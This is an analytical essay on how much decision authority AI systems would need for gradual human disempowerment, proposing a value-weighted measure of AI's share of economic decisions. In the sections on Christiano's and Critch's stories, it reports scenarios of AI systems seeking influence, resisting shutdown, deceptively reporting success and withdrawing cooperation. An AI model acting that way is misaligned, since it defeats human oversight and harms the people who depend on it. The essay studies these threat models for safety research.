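# How much decision authority AI would need for gradual disempowerment

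## What it means for an AI system to decide

Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, caused by many small steps in which AI replaces people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the more familiar picture of AI risk, in which a powerful system suddenly seizes control. In the paper's account, no seizure is needed, because firms, governments and individuals hand over work and judgement when a machine does the job better or more cheaply. Institutions that served people partly because they needed people's labour then stop needing it. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises on careers, adds in its profile *Gradual disempowerment* that the first adopters would experience this as success. A financial firm whose AI out-trades its human rivals would see only the profits, and the rivals would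 copy it.

Proxy failure is harm that comes from pursuing a measurable stand-in for a goal after the stand-in has stopped tracking the goal. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the example of a university department that counts publications because good research is hard to measure. At first, the count and the quality of the research rise together. Then the researchers start submitting near-copies of one paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) raises the same worry about a whole society in which AI systems pursue such stand-ins.

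Both ideas depend on how much authority AI systems hold. A system with a badly chosen target can do limited harm if it can only write memos for a sceptical reader, but far more if it controls the company's bank account. Nobody has yet said how much authority would be enough. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that Kulveit and colleagues list finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as a task for future research. Any number offered as a threshold is therefore an addition to these accounts that their authors have not endorsed.

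### Authority over an order

Decision authority is the power to determine what is done, as distinct from informing or advising whoever determines it. In a hypothetical company whose purchasing department issues 10,000 orders a day, whoever or whatever determines the supplier, quantity and price of an order holds decision authority over that order. A colleague who compiles the price list does not, because they only inform the decision. Kulveit and colleagues include the choice of suppliers, along with hiring and investment, among the business decisions that AI might increasingly make.

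An AI agent could take over such work. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools to take actions. A tool is software through which the model affects something outside itself, such as a web browser or the company's ordering system. An agent may have very little authority. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can run alone on a simple, well-defined task.

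### Five stages of a decision

Often no single person or system makes a decision, because its parts can be divided among several. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided the process into initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which to pursue), implementation and monitoring. They argued that large corporations, big professional partnerships and non-profits all keep ratification and monitoring separate from initiation and implementation, because the managers who propose and execute do not bear most of the financial consequences and so need somebody else to check them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) made a similar division for machines, proposing that automation can apply separately to acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out.

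Neither scheme has a stage for setting the decision's aim, which is where proxy failure begins. Adding it gives five stages: setting the aim, listing the options, choosing one, carrying it out, and reviewing or undoing it. In the purchasing department, management might set the aim as the lowest total cost with delivery within ten days. Someone then narrows 400 possible suppliers to a shortlist, picks one, sends the order and commits the money. Later, someone compares the delivery with the order and, if necessary, cancels the contract or drops the supplier.

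An AI system can take on almost any subset of these steps. A search tool only lists options. An electronic ordering system carries out buyers' choices, and a fraud detector reviews them afterwards. An agent might choose the supplier for all 10,000 orders while people still set the aim and keep the right to cancel. By Fama and Jensen's reasoning, the arrangement to worry about is one where the same system both places the orders and checks them, because separating those tasks protects the owners.

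Listing the options can matter as much as choosing among them. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off. For example, a buyer who is shown three of 400 suppliers can choose only among those three. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes the same point about laboratories, where anyone who controls which hypotheses and evidence reach the scientist shapes the decision, even without the right to approve it.

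A company can also lose control of the aim in a less visible way. Park put business dilemmas to OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before and one from after alignment training, the fine-tuning by which a vendor steers a model towards values such as safety and honesty. Across 20 two-way choices, the trained Llama was substantially less able than the untrained one to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. When Park asked the models to rank the claims of different stakeholders, training had shifted the ranking in particular directions rather than making it neutral. When a company buys such a model, the vendor may therefore set part of the company's aim. The evidence is limited because the scenarios were written ones and only Llama could be compared before and after training. For the commercial models, the effect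 of training is inferred from how rigidly they behaved.

### A ladder of authority

Rankings of machine autonomy are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment to the levels now used for driverless cars. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues name five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Even at their highest level, a person still monitors the agent. A scale for decision authority has to distinguish between having a person who watches and can stop an order and having no person at all. The adapted scale has five levels.

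1. AI informs. The system reports that steel prices have risen and that one supplier has delivered late all spring. A buyer works out what to do about it.
2. AI recommends. The system names a supplier and a quantity for each order. The buyer places the order and may ignore the advice.
3. AI acts after approval. The system picks the supplier, fills in the order and sends it once a buyer clicks "approve".
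4. AI acts unless stopped. The day's orders go out at five o'clock except for those a buyer has blocked.
5. AI acts and nobody looks. The orders go out, and no person examines them before or afterwards.

The largest change comes when a system that needed approval starts to act unless stopped, because human inattention then allows actions instead of blocking them. If a company's buyers are all ill for a day, a system that needs approval orders nothing and somebody notices by the afternoon, while one that acts unless stopped orders 10,000 items without anyone checking them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that permission to act directly can change the speed, scope and reversibility of the consequences, and can remove a chance to review the action beforehand.

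Real departments will give an AI system different levels of authority for different purchases. A system might order screws without review but need a person's signature for a five-year cleaning contract. This is sensible, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends something like it. Tasks with irreversible effects, such as executing a trade or sending an external email, need tighter limits on authority than drafting does. However, mixed levels of authority can make a simple count of decisions misleading. If 9,500 small orders average $100 and 500 large ones average $20,000, a system that handles only the small ones decides 95% of the orders but less than 9% of the spending.

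The low steps may also be unsafe. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that an AI that can only advise may still erode a person's power if each use of the advice deepens the person's reliance on it.

### Formal and effective authority

The ladder describes rules, and practice can differ from them. Formal authority is the right to decide under law, contract or company rules. Effective authority is the ability to change what happens. The distinction comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which calls effective authority "real" authority and explains how the two can diverge.

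In their model, a superior and a subordinate look for a project. The superior has probability p of learning what each project is worth, and the subordinate has probability q. The superior picks her own favourite if she knows what the projects are worth, and otherwise approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because overruling him would mean guessing, and a guess could easily be worse. The subordinate therefore decides in a fraction (1 − p) × q of cases, despite having no formal right to. In this model, approving proposals without checking them is a reasonable response to having too little time.

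In the purchasing department, q in the formula is 1 because an AI system prepares every order. A buyer must approve each one, which leaves 2.9 seconds per order over an eight-hour day. If the buyer instead studies 200 orders properly and approves the rest without studying them, p is 0.02. The system then has effective authority over 98% of the orders, even though the buyer has approved all of them.

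Whether this does any harm is a separate matter, and the model is useful here as well. Let B be the value to the superior of her favourite project, and let α, a number between 0 and 1, be the fraction of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, she can expect

p × B + (1 − p) × q × α × B.

With α at 0.95, the company in the example gets about 95% of what perfectly informed buying would give it, and its savings on salaries probably exceed the shortfall. With α at 0.3, it gets about 31%. The system has the same authority in both cases. Authority measures how exposed the company is, while the damage depends on how far the system's target has drifted from what the company wants. Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed, but the concern about proxy failure is that α falls over time while the buyer keeps checking the same 200 orders.

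Courts have already faced the gap between formal and effective authority. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, computes a score for each person and passes it to lenders, who formally make the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under EU data protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, the judges relied on a German court's finding that lenders refused almost every applicant with a poor score. On the ladder, SCHUFA's software only informs, but the court considered its effect on loan applications. The ruling presumably wouldn't apply where a lender gave the score little weight.

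Office routine can shift effective authority to an AI system without any change to the formal rules on who decides. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) contrasts two workplaces. In one, staff can question a system's recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the same recommendations become default assignments that employees must justify overriding. A purchasing department that requires a written explanation whenever a buyer departs from the suggested supplier has moved much of the way towards "acts unless stopped", even if its manual describes the arrangement differently. Technical access can also give a system more effective authority than the rules allow. An agent that holds the password to the payments system can make payments even if company policy forbids it.

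### Use, automation and authority

Most published figures about AI in the economy don't measure its authority to make decisions. Some count how many people or firms use AI, and others estimate automation, the share of tasks that machines perform. Use, automation and authority can each change without the others. In a purchasing department, every buyer may consult a chatbot each morning, and AI may write every order form and follow up on every late delivery, while people still choose each supplier. Use is then universal and automation extensive, but AI has almost no authority over the choice of supplier. AI could also have that authority when few people use it, if a single system maintained by two engineers chose every supplier on its own and the buyers never used an AI product.

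Two of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose come close to measuring decision authority: the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. But they also argue that economies and states serve people largely because they depend on human labour, so widespread automation could weaken human influence even if people still made the decisions. Low readings on a measure of decision authority would therefore not rule out disempowerment through automation.

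On that route, authority has to pass to AI systems and then stay there unchecked. Four conditions describe what this would involve, and each lends itself to measurement:

- AI systems pick the option in a large share of economic decisions, weighted by value.
- Human approval no longer catches and reverses their bad decisions.
- Overseers cannot learn what the systems did, why, or whether the result is good.
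- People cannot take the decisions back at a bearable cost and in time.

These conditions can occur separately. A purchasing department could let its system place all 10,000 orders without human review and still keep full logs, short contracts and enough experienced buyers to take over again quickly. Its staff would no longer choose or check the orders, but they could still find out what happened and change the arrangement.

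## Four stories of lost control and the conditions they set

A story of lost control may not need all four conditions. Four published accounts are detailed enough to test: two in Christiano's *What failure looks like*, one by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, and the one by Kulveit and colleagues. Here a condition is required if the events would stop without it, helpful if it only makes them faster or more likely, and not needed if they would unfold the same way without it. These ratings are an interpretation, since none of the accounts classifies conditions this way, and the accounts are loose enough that another reader could rate some conditions differently.

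### When measurable goals take over

The slower of Christiano's two stories begins with the idea that machine learning helps most with goals that can be measured. A system can learn by trial and error to reduce reported crime, because regular figures show whether the last attempt worked. There are no such figures for crimes that were prevented.

Companies, police forces and legislatures adopt systems that pursue such scores, and at first the results are good. When a score stops matching its purpose, people notice and fix it by choosing a better target or banning a particular abuse. This stops working when the whole arrangement grows too complicated for people to fix by thinking about it. They then leave the repair to trial and error too, which needs its own measurable target. After that, the police lower the number of complaints by suppressing them, and companies raise profits by manipulating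 customers and regulators. When people attempt a large reform, the systems work against it.

Something like the early part of this story has happened without AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, describes CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity. Its figures affect officers' pay and promotion. One year, reported crime in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40%. Clarke thinks people eventually caught the tampering with the figures because human institutions are fairly easy to understand from outside, and worries that AI systems are not. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that an AI system that replaces one employee is easier to inspect than the employee was. The difficulty would come if a single system replaced a whole institution.

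Christiano's story depends on AI making a large share of decisions, though he never gives a figure or states the assumption. Clarke infers the assumption from one of Christiano's comments and from the scope of the story, in which AI ends up running companies, law enforcement and legislation.

Humans can keep formal approval over decisions after they have lost effective control. Investors still own their shares and legislators still pass laws, but when an investor tries to use the profits to change something, deceptive advisers falsely report success. Approval does have to stop being effective, because otherwise people would keep correcting the targets. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), the remaining formalities might even speed up the loss of control, because an institution that keeps a public register of objections, with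 auditors who appear to review them, looks accountable and can delegate more aggressively.

Opacity does most of the work, because the repairs stop when people can no longer see what is wrong. But it may not be the only thing that stops them. Clarke found the original story thin on why people couldn't put matters right later, and proposed five reasons:

- Whoever gives up AI first loses out to competitors.
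- The people who profit from it lobby against restrictions.
- Honest observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, since the available statistics keep improving.
- Society loses the skills to manage without AI, as most medical and law schools close.
- The AI systems may resist.

Several of these reasons could keep a society from fixing a problem it fully understood. Clarke's closest precedent is the colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes with guns devastated those without them, so each tribe had good reason to sell land for guns. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Clarke calls such cases far from decisive, but they suggest that a close variant of Christiano's story could work with less opacity than his version requires.

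### A failure with no way back

Christiano's other story adds systems that seek influence. Training tries many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would score well too, because systems that perform well are given more to do. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such a system.

Influence-seeking systems stay useful for as long as that benefits them. Occasionally one fails badly: an automated company disappears with its money, or a law enforcement system resists when people try to shut it down. People fix these small failures, perhaps so well that no medium-sized failure ever alarms them into action. Meanwhile, they come to depend on automation so heavily that society could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack puts some of the systems in circumstances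 unlike those they were trained on. Their failures set off others, and the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because they now have more to gain from the aftermath than from being useful.

In another version, no disaster occurs. Armies, police forces and bureaucracies automate until a commander gives an order and nothing happens. Any attempt to respond has to go through the same automated systems, which leaves the commander with full formal authority but no effective authority.

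Neither version needs AI to make most economic decisions. A country whose power grid, payments and army all relied on one faulty model could be in this position while people still did nearly all the buying, hiring and investing. If AI made a large share of economic decisions, either version would be more likely, because failures would have more places to spread.

Approval also has to fail, but only when the crisis comes, which makes the failure hard to measure. Until then the systems behave well. A reviewer who checked their decisions every day for ten years would find few bad ones and reverse them, but that record wouldn't show whether the reviewer could stop a system that no longer cooperated.

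This story also requires opacity, though here overseers miss a motive, and they could read every log without finding it. Christiano argues that people can suppress influence-seeking systems only while they understand more than the systems do. Once the systems outthink them, people have to automate the suppression as well, and the automated suppressor may itself seek influence. The loss of revocability is explicit in the story, which centers on the point after which society cannot recover.

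### Firms that need only each other

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, describes how an economy could run without people, which Christiano says little about. In his story, technology companies sell software that advises managers, and managers discover that it can also direct their staff. Companies that use it close deals faster, so the others have to copy them. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities become mostly automated and begin to trade with each other and with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything.

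Critch calls the result a "production web", a closed loop of firms that can keep producing and maintaining themselves with no human input. One firm develops software that upgrades the management software, and within a few years most of the firms have replaced all their workers, on generous terms. Goods become so cheap that it is hard to prove in court that the firms have done any harm. By the time people agree that the firms' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the firms, and the factories are well defended. The firms eventually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

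Critch retells the story with different details, such as engineers losing their jobs before managers, or banks automating instead of dropping out. A fast version takes little more than a year and includes a programme of free houses, which keeps most people happy. The ending barely changes, because competition rewards any firm that removes its slow human steps, whichever firm goes first.

In this story, AI must make nearly all the decisions, but only in particular sectors. Suppose, using invented figures, that the sectors in the loop account for 30% of the value of all decisions in an economy. If AI makes 95% of the decisions there and 5% elsewhere, its share of the whole is 32%. If it makes 60% of the decisions in every sector, its share is almost twice as high, but people are still involved in every supply chain. An economy-wide average could therefore fail to reveal a production web at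 all.

Loss of effective approval is required in Critch's story, because firms that wait for approval fall behind their competitors. Boards of directors remain, but they are overwhelmed. Opacity helps by delaying the response, but the outcome is the same without it. In one version, the firms switch to digital currencies that leave no paper trail, and auditors learn little. In another, the firms keep using banks and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules then boom, and the stricter ones give way or fall behind. Loss of revocability is also required. Governments find that they could close the firms only by fighting a civil war against them and everyone who relies on them.

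The weak point is the pace of adoption. The story needs a good part of the economy to make the most efficient change every time, but a later commenter on Critch's post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel. Critch has grown more confident, though his figures are personal judgements. In 2021 he gave at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century. By 2024, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he put the chance of extinction through a gradual handover to AI at about 50%.

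### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that requires neither a closed loop nor a hidden motive. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has been about 60% for over a century. Such an economy serves people fairly well without anyone intending it to, because businesses sell to people and cannot run without their labour. If AI does the work, most people lose the wages that gave businesses a reason to serve them, and they can no longer halt production by striking.

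States have similarly depended on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, so they can be less responsive to them. Ideas have also depended on people to spread them. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

A remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens depend more on the government and it depends less on them. Nobody has to plan any of this, and each AI system may be doing exactly what its owner asked.

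This is why failed approval would contribute to gradual disempowerment but isn't necessary for it. A manager who checked every decision against the company's interests would rightly approve nearly all of them, even as the economy as a whole drifted away from what people need. Kulveit and colleagues do expect close oversight to fail, because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale, and because firms that insist on oversight will lose to firms that don't. That would speed up the drift, as would systems too complex for regulators to follow. But the drift doesn't depend on secrecy, since companies already lobby openly against AI regulation and states compete openly over AI.

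The account does require AI to displace people broadly, because if it displaced them only in the economy, they could still protect themselves through their votes and their place in the army and the civil service. AI's share of economic decisions captures only part of this breadth, and automation could weaken people's influence even if that share were small. The "required" mark for share is therefore less secure here than in Critch's story.

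### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose their influence over where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms.

The relative form could look like success. Suppose an economy grows a hundredfold while the share that people direct falls from 90% to 5%. People then direct more than five times as much as before and may live very well, while the other 95% serves purposes they did not choose. Elections could continue, but with politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean. Kulveit and colleagues compare the cultural outcome to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vibrant than ever but who have little influence over the states around them.

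In the absolute form of disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or markets stop maintaining the supply chains that only people need. People can't understand the law without a machine to explain it, and the state treats its citizens as a security risk. Owning shares might not protect anyone for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the argument that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite their strong starting position.

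Relative disempowerment is easier to reach than absolute disempowerment and harder to notice. It can occur while property rights hold and courts work, so for years people might keep the means to reverse it but see no reason to use them. Christiano's story of measurable goals mostly describes relative disempowerment, while Critch's story ends in absolute disempowerment.

### The stories against the four conditions

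| Story | Large AI share of decisions | Failure of effective approval | Opacity | Loss of revocability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, measurable goals | Required (implied) | Required, though approval may survive in name | Required | Required |
| *What failure looks like*, correlated failure | Helpful | Required once the crisis begins | Required | Required |
| Critch, production web | Required, and nearly complete in certain sectors | Required | Helpful | Required |
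| Kulveit and colleagues, institutions that stop needing people | Required, and broad | Helpful | Helpful | Required |

Loss of revocability is the only condition that all four stories require. This is partly true by definition, since a loss of influence that people could undo would not be lasting. A society with high readings on only the other three measures would be exposed to the loss of control these stories describe, but it could still recover.

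The share column is marked "required" for three stories, but each needs a different measurement. A single percentage for the whole economy would best suit the story of measurable goals. Critch's story would need separate figures for the sectors that could supply each other, and Kulveit and colleagues' story would also need figures from government and culture.

### Whether an aligned firm would go the same way

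Even complete delegation may not be enough to cause a loss of control. Christiano raised this objection in the comments on Critch's post. If a firm's AI systems were aligned with its shareholders, meaning that they did what the shareholders wanted, competition would still lead the firm to automate completely and join the same network of trade. But it would be earning money for shareholders who need food and oxygen. Christiano asked at what point such a firm would begin to act against them, and why its automated chief executive wouldn't just explain the danger to the board.

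Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that small shortfalls can compound. A value of 0.9999 looks as good as 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero. In his account of how the shortfall might grow, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to manage with fewer. The executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but they fail to agree. Critch therefore sees the central failure as a failure of bargaining between firms.

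Christiano disagreed, replying that a system that keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they want is a textbook case of misalignment. He also doubted that firms would gain much by neglecting people. He estimated that if one owner reinvests 95% of their income while everyone else reinvests 99%, that owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, the share would fall by closer to a third, which strengthens his argument. Critch thought that small advantages would add up without alarming regulators, and that owners who wanted influence would end up copying or investing in the most ruthless firms. Christiano asked why the ruthless firms would be ahead to begin with, and they never resolved the disagreement.

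In the purchasing department model, this dispute is about α, the fraction of the best possible result that a company can expect when the system chooses. Christiano thinks α could stay close to 1 even if the system chooses everything. Critch expects owners to accept a lower α each time they drop a check. Christiano has the stronger case on this narrow point, because Critch never shows how a firm that stayed well aligned would harm its owners. But Critch does show how a board could knowingly give up effective approval through a series of sensible concessions, without any deception by the AI. Since both expect firms to automate fully, a high AI share of decisions would not show which of them is right.

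### When a loss becomes permanent

Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki address the same gap in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, their October 2026 failure-mode analysis. They divide the gradual route into steps: authority passes to AI, people's influence erodes, and people lose the realistic means of restoring it. Each step needs its own evidence. Delegation alone doesn't establish the outcome, because people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. People also don't have to supervise every action to keep meaningful influence.

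Sienicki and Sienicki use H for the influence people have now, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Q for the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently, given a specified hazardous process. A country that had automated most of its administration but still trained officials and rehearsed working without the software might have a low H and a high Q. A country where people still made most decisions but had closed the schools that trained their successors might have a high H and a low Q. Neither quantity has a calibrated scale, and even a very low Q would not show that the loss had already happened. Showing that would require evidence of why people could no longer regain their influence, which is difficult to gather in advance.

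*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* sets a less absolute test, the "reversibility threshold". Beyond it, societies could still rebuild human expertise in principle, but doing so would be so expensive that institutions would rationally choose not to. The threshold depends on how fast AI improves, how deeply institutions have delegated, and how the loss of human skill is spread among them. The paper leaves the threshold's value as a research question. Kulveit and colleagues did the same with their tipping points, and also left open how to tell AI that augments people from AI that displaces them.

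Delegation might also stop well before any such point. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that reinforces the trend and leave out the opposition it would provoke. Societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes turn back. Jedlička draws on the historian Alex Roland's view that technology creates options and people decide whether to take them.

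The charge is a little too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that those who resist will lose to those who don't, and that AI-equipped police could break up protests before they started. But they don't estimate how strong the resistance would be, and neither does Jedlička, whose historical cases are illustrations. If Jedlička is right, AI's share of decisions could rise steadily for years and then stall, reverse or diverge between countries, and nobody could predict the end point from the early trend.

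## Counting the share of economic decisions made by AI

A claim that AI makes 30% of an economy's decisions could describe anything from widespread use of software that reorders screws to control over most new investment. To make such a figure precise, divide the economy into functions, such as buying materials, hiring, lending and household shopping. Give each function a weight w for its value, so that the weights add up to 1, and let a be the fraction of decisions in that function in which an AI system picks the option. The decision share, S, is then

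S = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + … + wₙ × aₙ

S is 0 if people pick every option and 1 if AI systems do. An AI system's choice counts even if a person then approves it, so S includes orders that a buyer approves with a click as well as orders that nobody sees. S excludes advice if the person who receives it still chooses. Advice that people follow almost automatically, such as SCHUFA's credit scores, is a borderline case, and the simplest solution is to calculate S both with and without it.

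The count should include households because consumers do most of the spending. Kulveit and colleagues treat recommending products to consumers as the counterpart of choosing suppliers for a firm. Under this definition, an agent that places the weekly grocery order decides every purchase in it, while a website that suggests ten kettles leaves the decision to the shopper.

### The choice of weight

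The choice of weights can greatly change AI's share of decisions. In the invented company below, the cost to undo is what the company would lose on return fees, severance pay and half-built factories if it reversed a year's decisions one month after making them.

| Function | Decisions a year | Money committed | Cost to undo | Options picked by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine purchasing | 1,000,000 | $200 million | $4 million | 90% |
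| Hiring | 1,000 | $100 million | $16 million | 30% |
| New plants and long contracts | 20 | $300 million | $180 million | 0% |

S is 90% if every decision counts equally, 35% if decisions are weighted by the money they commit, and 4% if they are weighted by the cost of undoing them. A journalist could therefore truthfully report that AI makes nine in ten of the company's decisions, even though people make almost all the ones that would be hard to reverse.

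The number of decisions is the least informative weight. A system that reorders screws every hour instead of every week makes 168 times as many decisions without gaining any authority. AI also greatly reduces the effort of making small decisions, so this version of S would probably rise towards 1 even if people still made every important decision.

Weighting by money is better, but raw spending also distorts the measure. Trading programs can buy and sell the same shares many times a day, so finance would outweigh every other function. Supply chains cause double counting, because the price of steel appears once when a parts maker buys it and again when a car company buys the part. Statisticians avoid this in GDP by counting value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it paid other firms for goods and services. S could do the same by giving each industry a total weight equal to its value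 added, then dividing that weight among the industry's functions according to the money they commit.

Weighting decisions by the cost to undo them comes closest to capturing the lasting loss that the stories describe. But companies rarely know this cost until they try to reverse something, and using it would mix AI's share of decisions with revocability, which is a separate condition. Money committed is therefore the most practical default weight, with the cost to undo as a second measure for the largest decisions.

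None of these weights accounts for the decision to delegate. A manager who hands purchasing to an AI system makes one decision, and the system then makes a million. If the manager can take purchasing back next week, people still have influence that S does not record, so a high S would show how much people had delegated but not whether they could reverse it.

### Who has the data

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several economic measures of human influence, though not S itself. One is AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital. National accounts have no such category. They divide income mainly between workers' pay and business owners' profits, so income generated by an AI system is counted as profit.

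Separating AI's contribution from the rest of a firm's income would require information from inside the firm. Suppose a company pays $1 million for an AI service that replaces $10 million of salaries. The vendor knows about the $1 million. The other $9 million is in the customer's profits, and only the customer could say how much of its profit came from AI. A statistical office could survey firms, though many would be guessing. If competition then forced the customer to cut its prices by $9 million, the gain would not appear in nominal GDP. AI could therefore do most of the work in an industry and still have a small share of its measured income.

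Another proposed measure is the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI. Measuring this would require a definition of "major", perhaps any decision large enough to go to the board, and a record of who drew up the options and who chose one. Companies hold this information in board papers, approval software and the logs of their AI systems. Auditors and regulators may see some of it, but the public sees very little. Board minutes may also fail to show AI's role, because they record who had formal authority. They could record that the directors approved an acquisition but omit that an AI system had compared 60 targets and recommended one.

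Unsupervised AI spending is probably the easiest of the three to measure, since every payment leaves a record. Banks and card networks know the amount and the recipient, but they may not be able to tell an AI agent from an employee if the agent uses its employer's ordinary login. The employer can, if its software records whether a person approved the payment. Adding two fields to each payment record, one for who initiated it and one for who approved it, would supply most of the data. However, the total could rise either because AI systems spend more or because people check less of what they spend.

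Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how wealth is distributed between industries that rely on AI and industries that rely on people. Company accounts and share prices make this comparatively easy, but the measure gives little information about who decides how the wealth is used.

Without better data, researchers tend to measure what goes into AI. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) tracks how economic action is spreading to software agents and robots, using data on AI investment, adoption by firms, robot installations, the energy demand of computing and shifts in the labour market. All its figures come from public statistics and institutional reports, so others can check the calculations, and it makes no causal claims about AI's effect on jobs or output. But a data centre may use the same electricity whether its models choose suppliers or draft emails, so none of these series could stand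 in for S.

### When wages no longer pay for most consumption

S has to be compared with a threshold, and the stories suggest two different ones: the point where people lose their income from work, and the point where they lose the power to halt production. The numerical thresholds below are constructions that depend on cut-offs someone else might set differently.

Kulveit and colleagues use US figures of about 60% of GDP for labour income and 70% for consumer spending. Even if workers paid no tax and saved nothing, their pay could cover at most 86% of that spending. The rest has to come from dividends, rents, pensions, government benefits or borrowing. The income threshold is a labour share of 35% of GDP if pay must be able to cover at least half of consumer spending, or about 23% if it must be able to cover at least a third.

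The latest official figures for labour's share are below 60%. In the second quarter of 2026, workers in US businesses outside farming received 52.8% of the value of output, the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The Commerce Department instead measures employees' pay and benefits as a percentage of gross domestic income (the total income earned from producing GDP). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income. Corporate profits reached a record share in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

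The 60% and 49.6% figures for labour's share are different measures, so the gap between them does not show that the share has dropped. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figure covers about 76% of GDP, leaving out farms, government, non-profits and households. It includes an estimate of self-employed earnings, based on the assumption that the self-employed earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. The Commerce Department's figure covers employees throughout the economy but leaves out self-employed earnings. The 60% comes from a third source, an international dataset kept by the University of Groningen and the University of California, Davis.

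The trend is clearer in a single series. According to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, the business measure of labour's share fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% at the start of 2026. It was mostly between 54% and 57% from 2010 onwards. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a November speech, covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share as "remarkably stable" for over a century, which doesn't fit this series well.

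AI is unlikely to explain much of the fall in the labour share, which began two decades before chatbots became popular. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reports that economists disagree about how much of the long decline reflects weaker bargaining power, automation in general or changes in how businesses record income. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says in Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026) that the recent productivity gains predate AI. The labour share shows how close the economy is to the income threshold, whatever the cause, but it is poor evidence of how much AI decides.

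Suppose that GDP stays the same and that all the pay AI displaces goes to owners. To bring the labour share down to 35%, AI would have to displace about 42% of all pay if the share started at 60%, or about 29% if it started at 49.6%. If AI picked the options in the work it took over and nowhere else, and if each function's weight matched its share of the wage bill, the income threshold would correspond to an S of roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

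That range is only a rough guide, because pay and decision-making can change independently. A warehouse robot can replace a packer without making any important decisions, while a system that picks all of a pension fund's investments may put only a few analysts out of work. A country could therefore pass the income threshold with a low S, or have a high S while most people still have paid jobs.

If everyone's pay stayed the same and GDP grew by 42%, labour's share would fall from 49.6% to 35%. People could cross this threshold while living as well as before, so it measures relative disempowerment. Pay may even rise on the way. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow as automation begins and then collapse before it is complete, so several years of rising wages wouldn't show that the threshold was far away.

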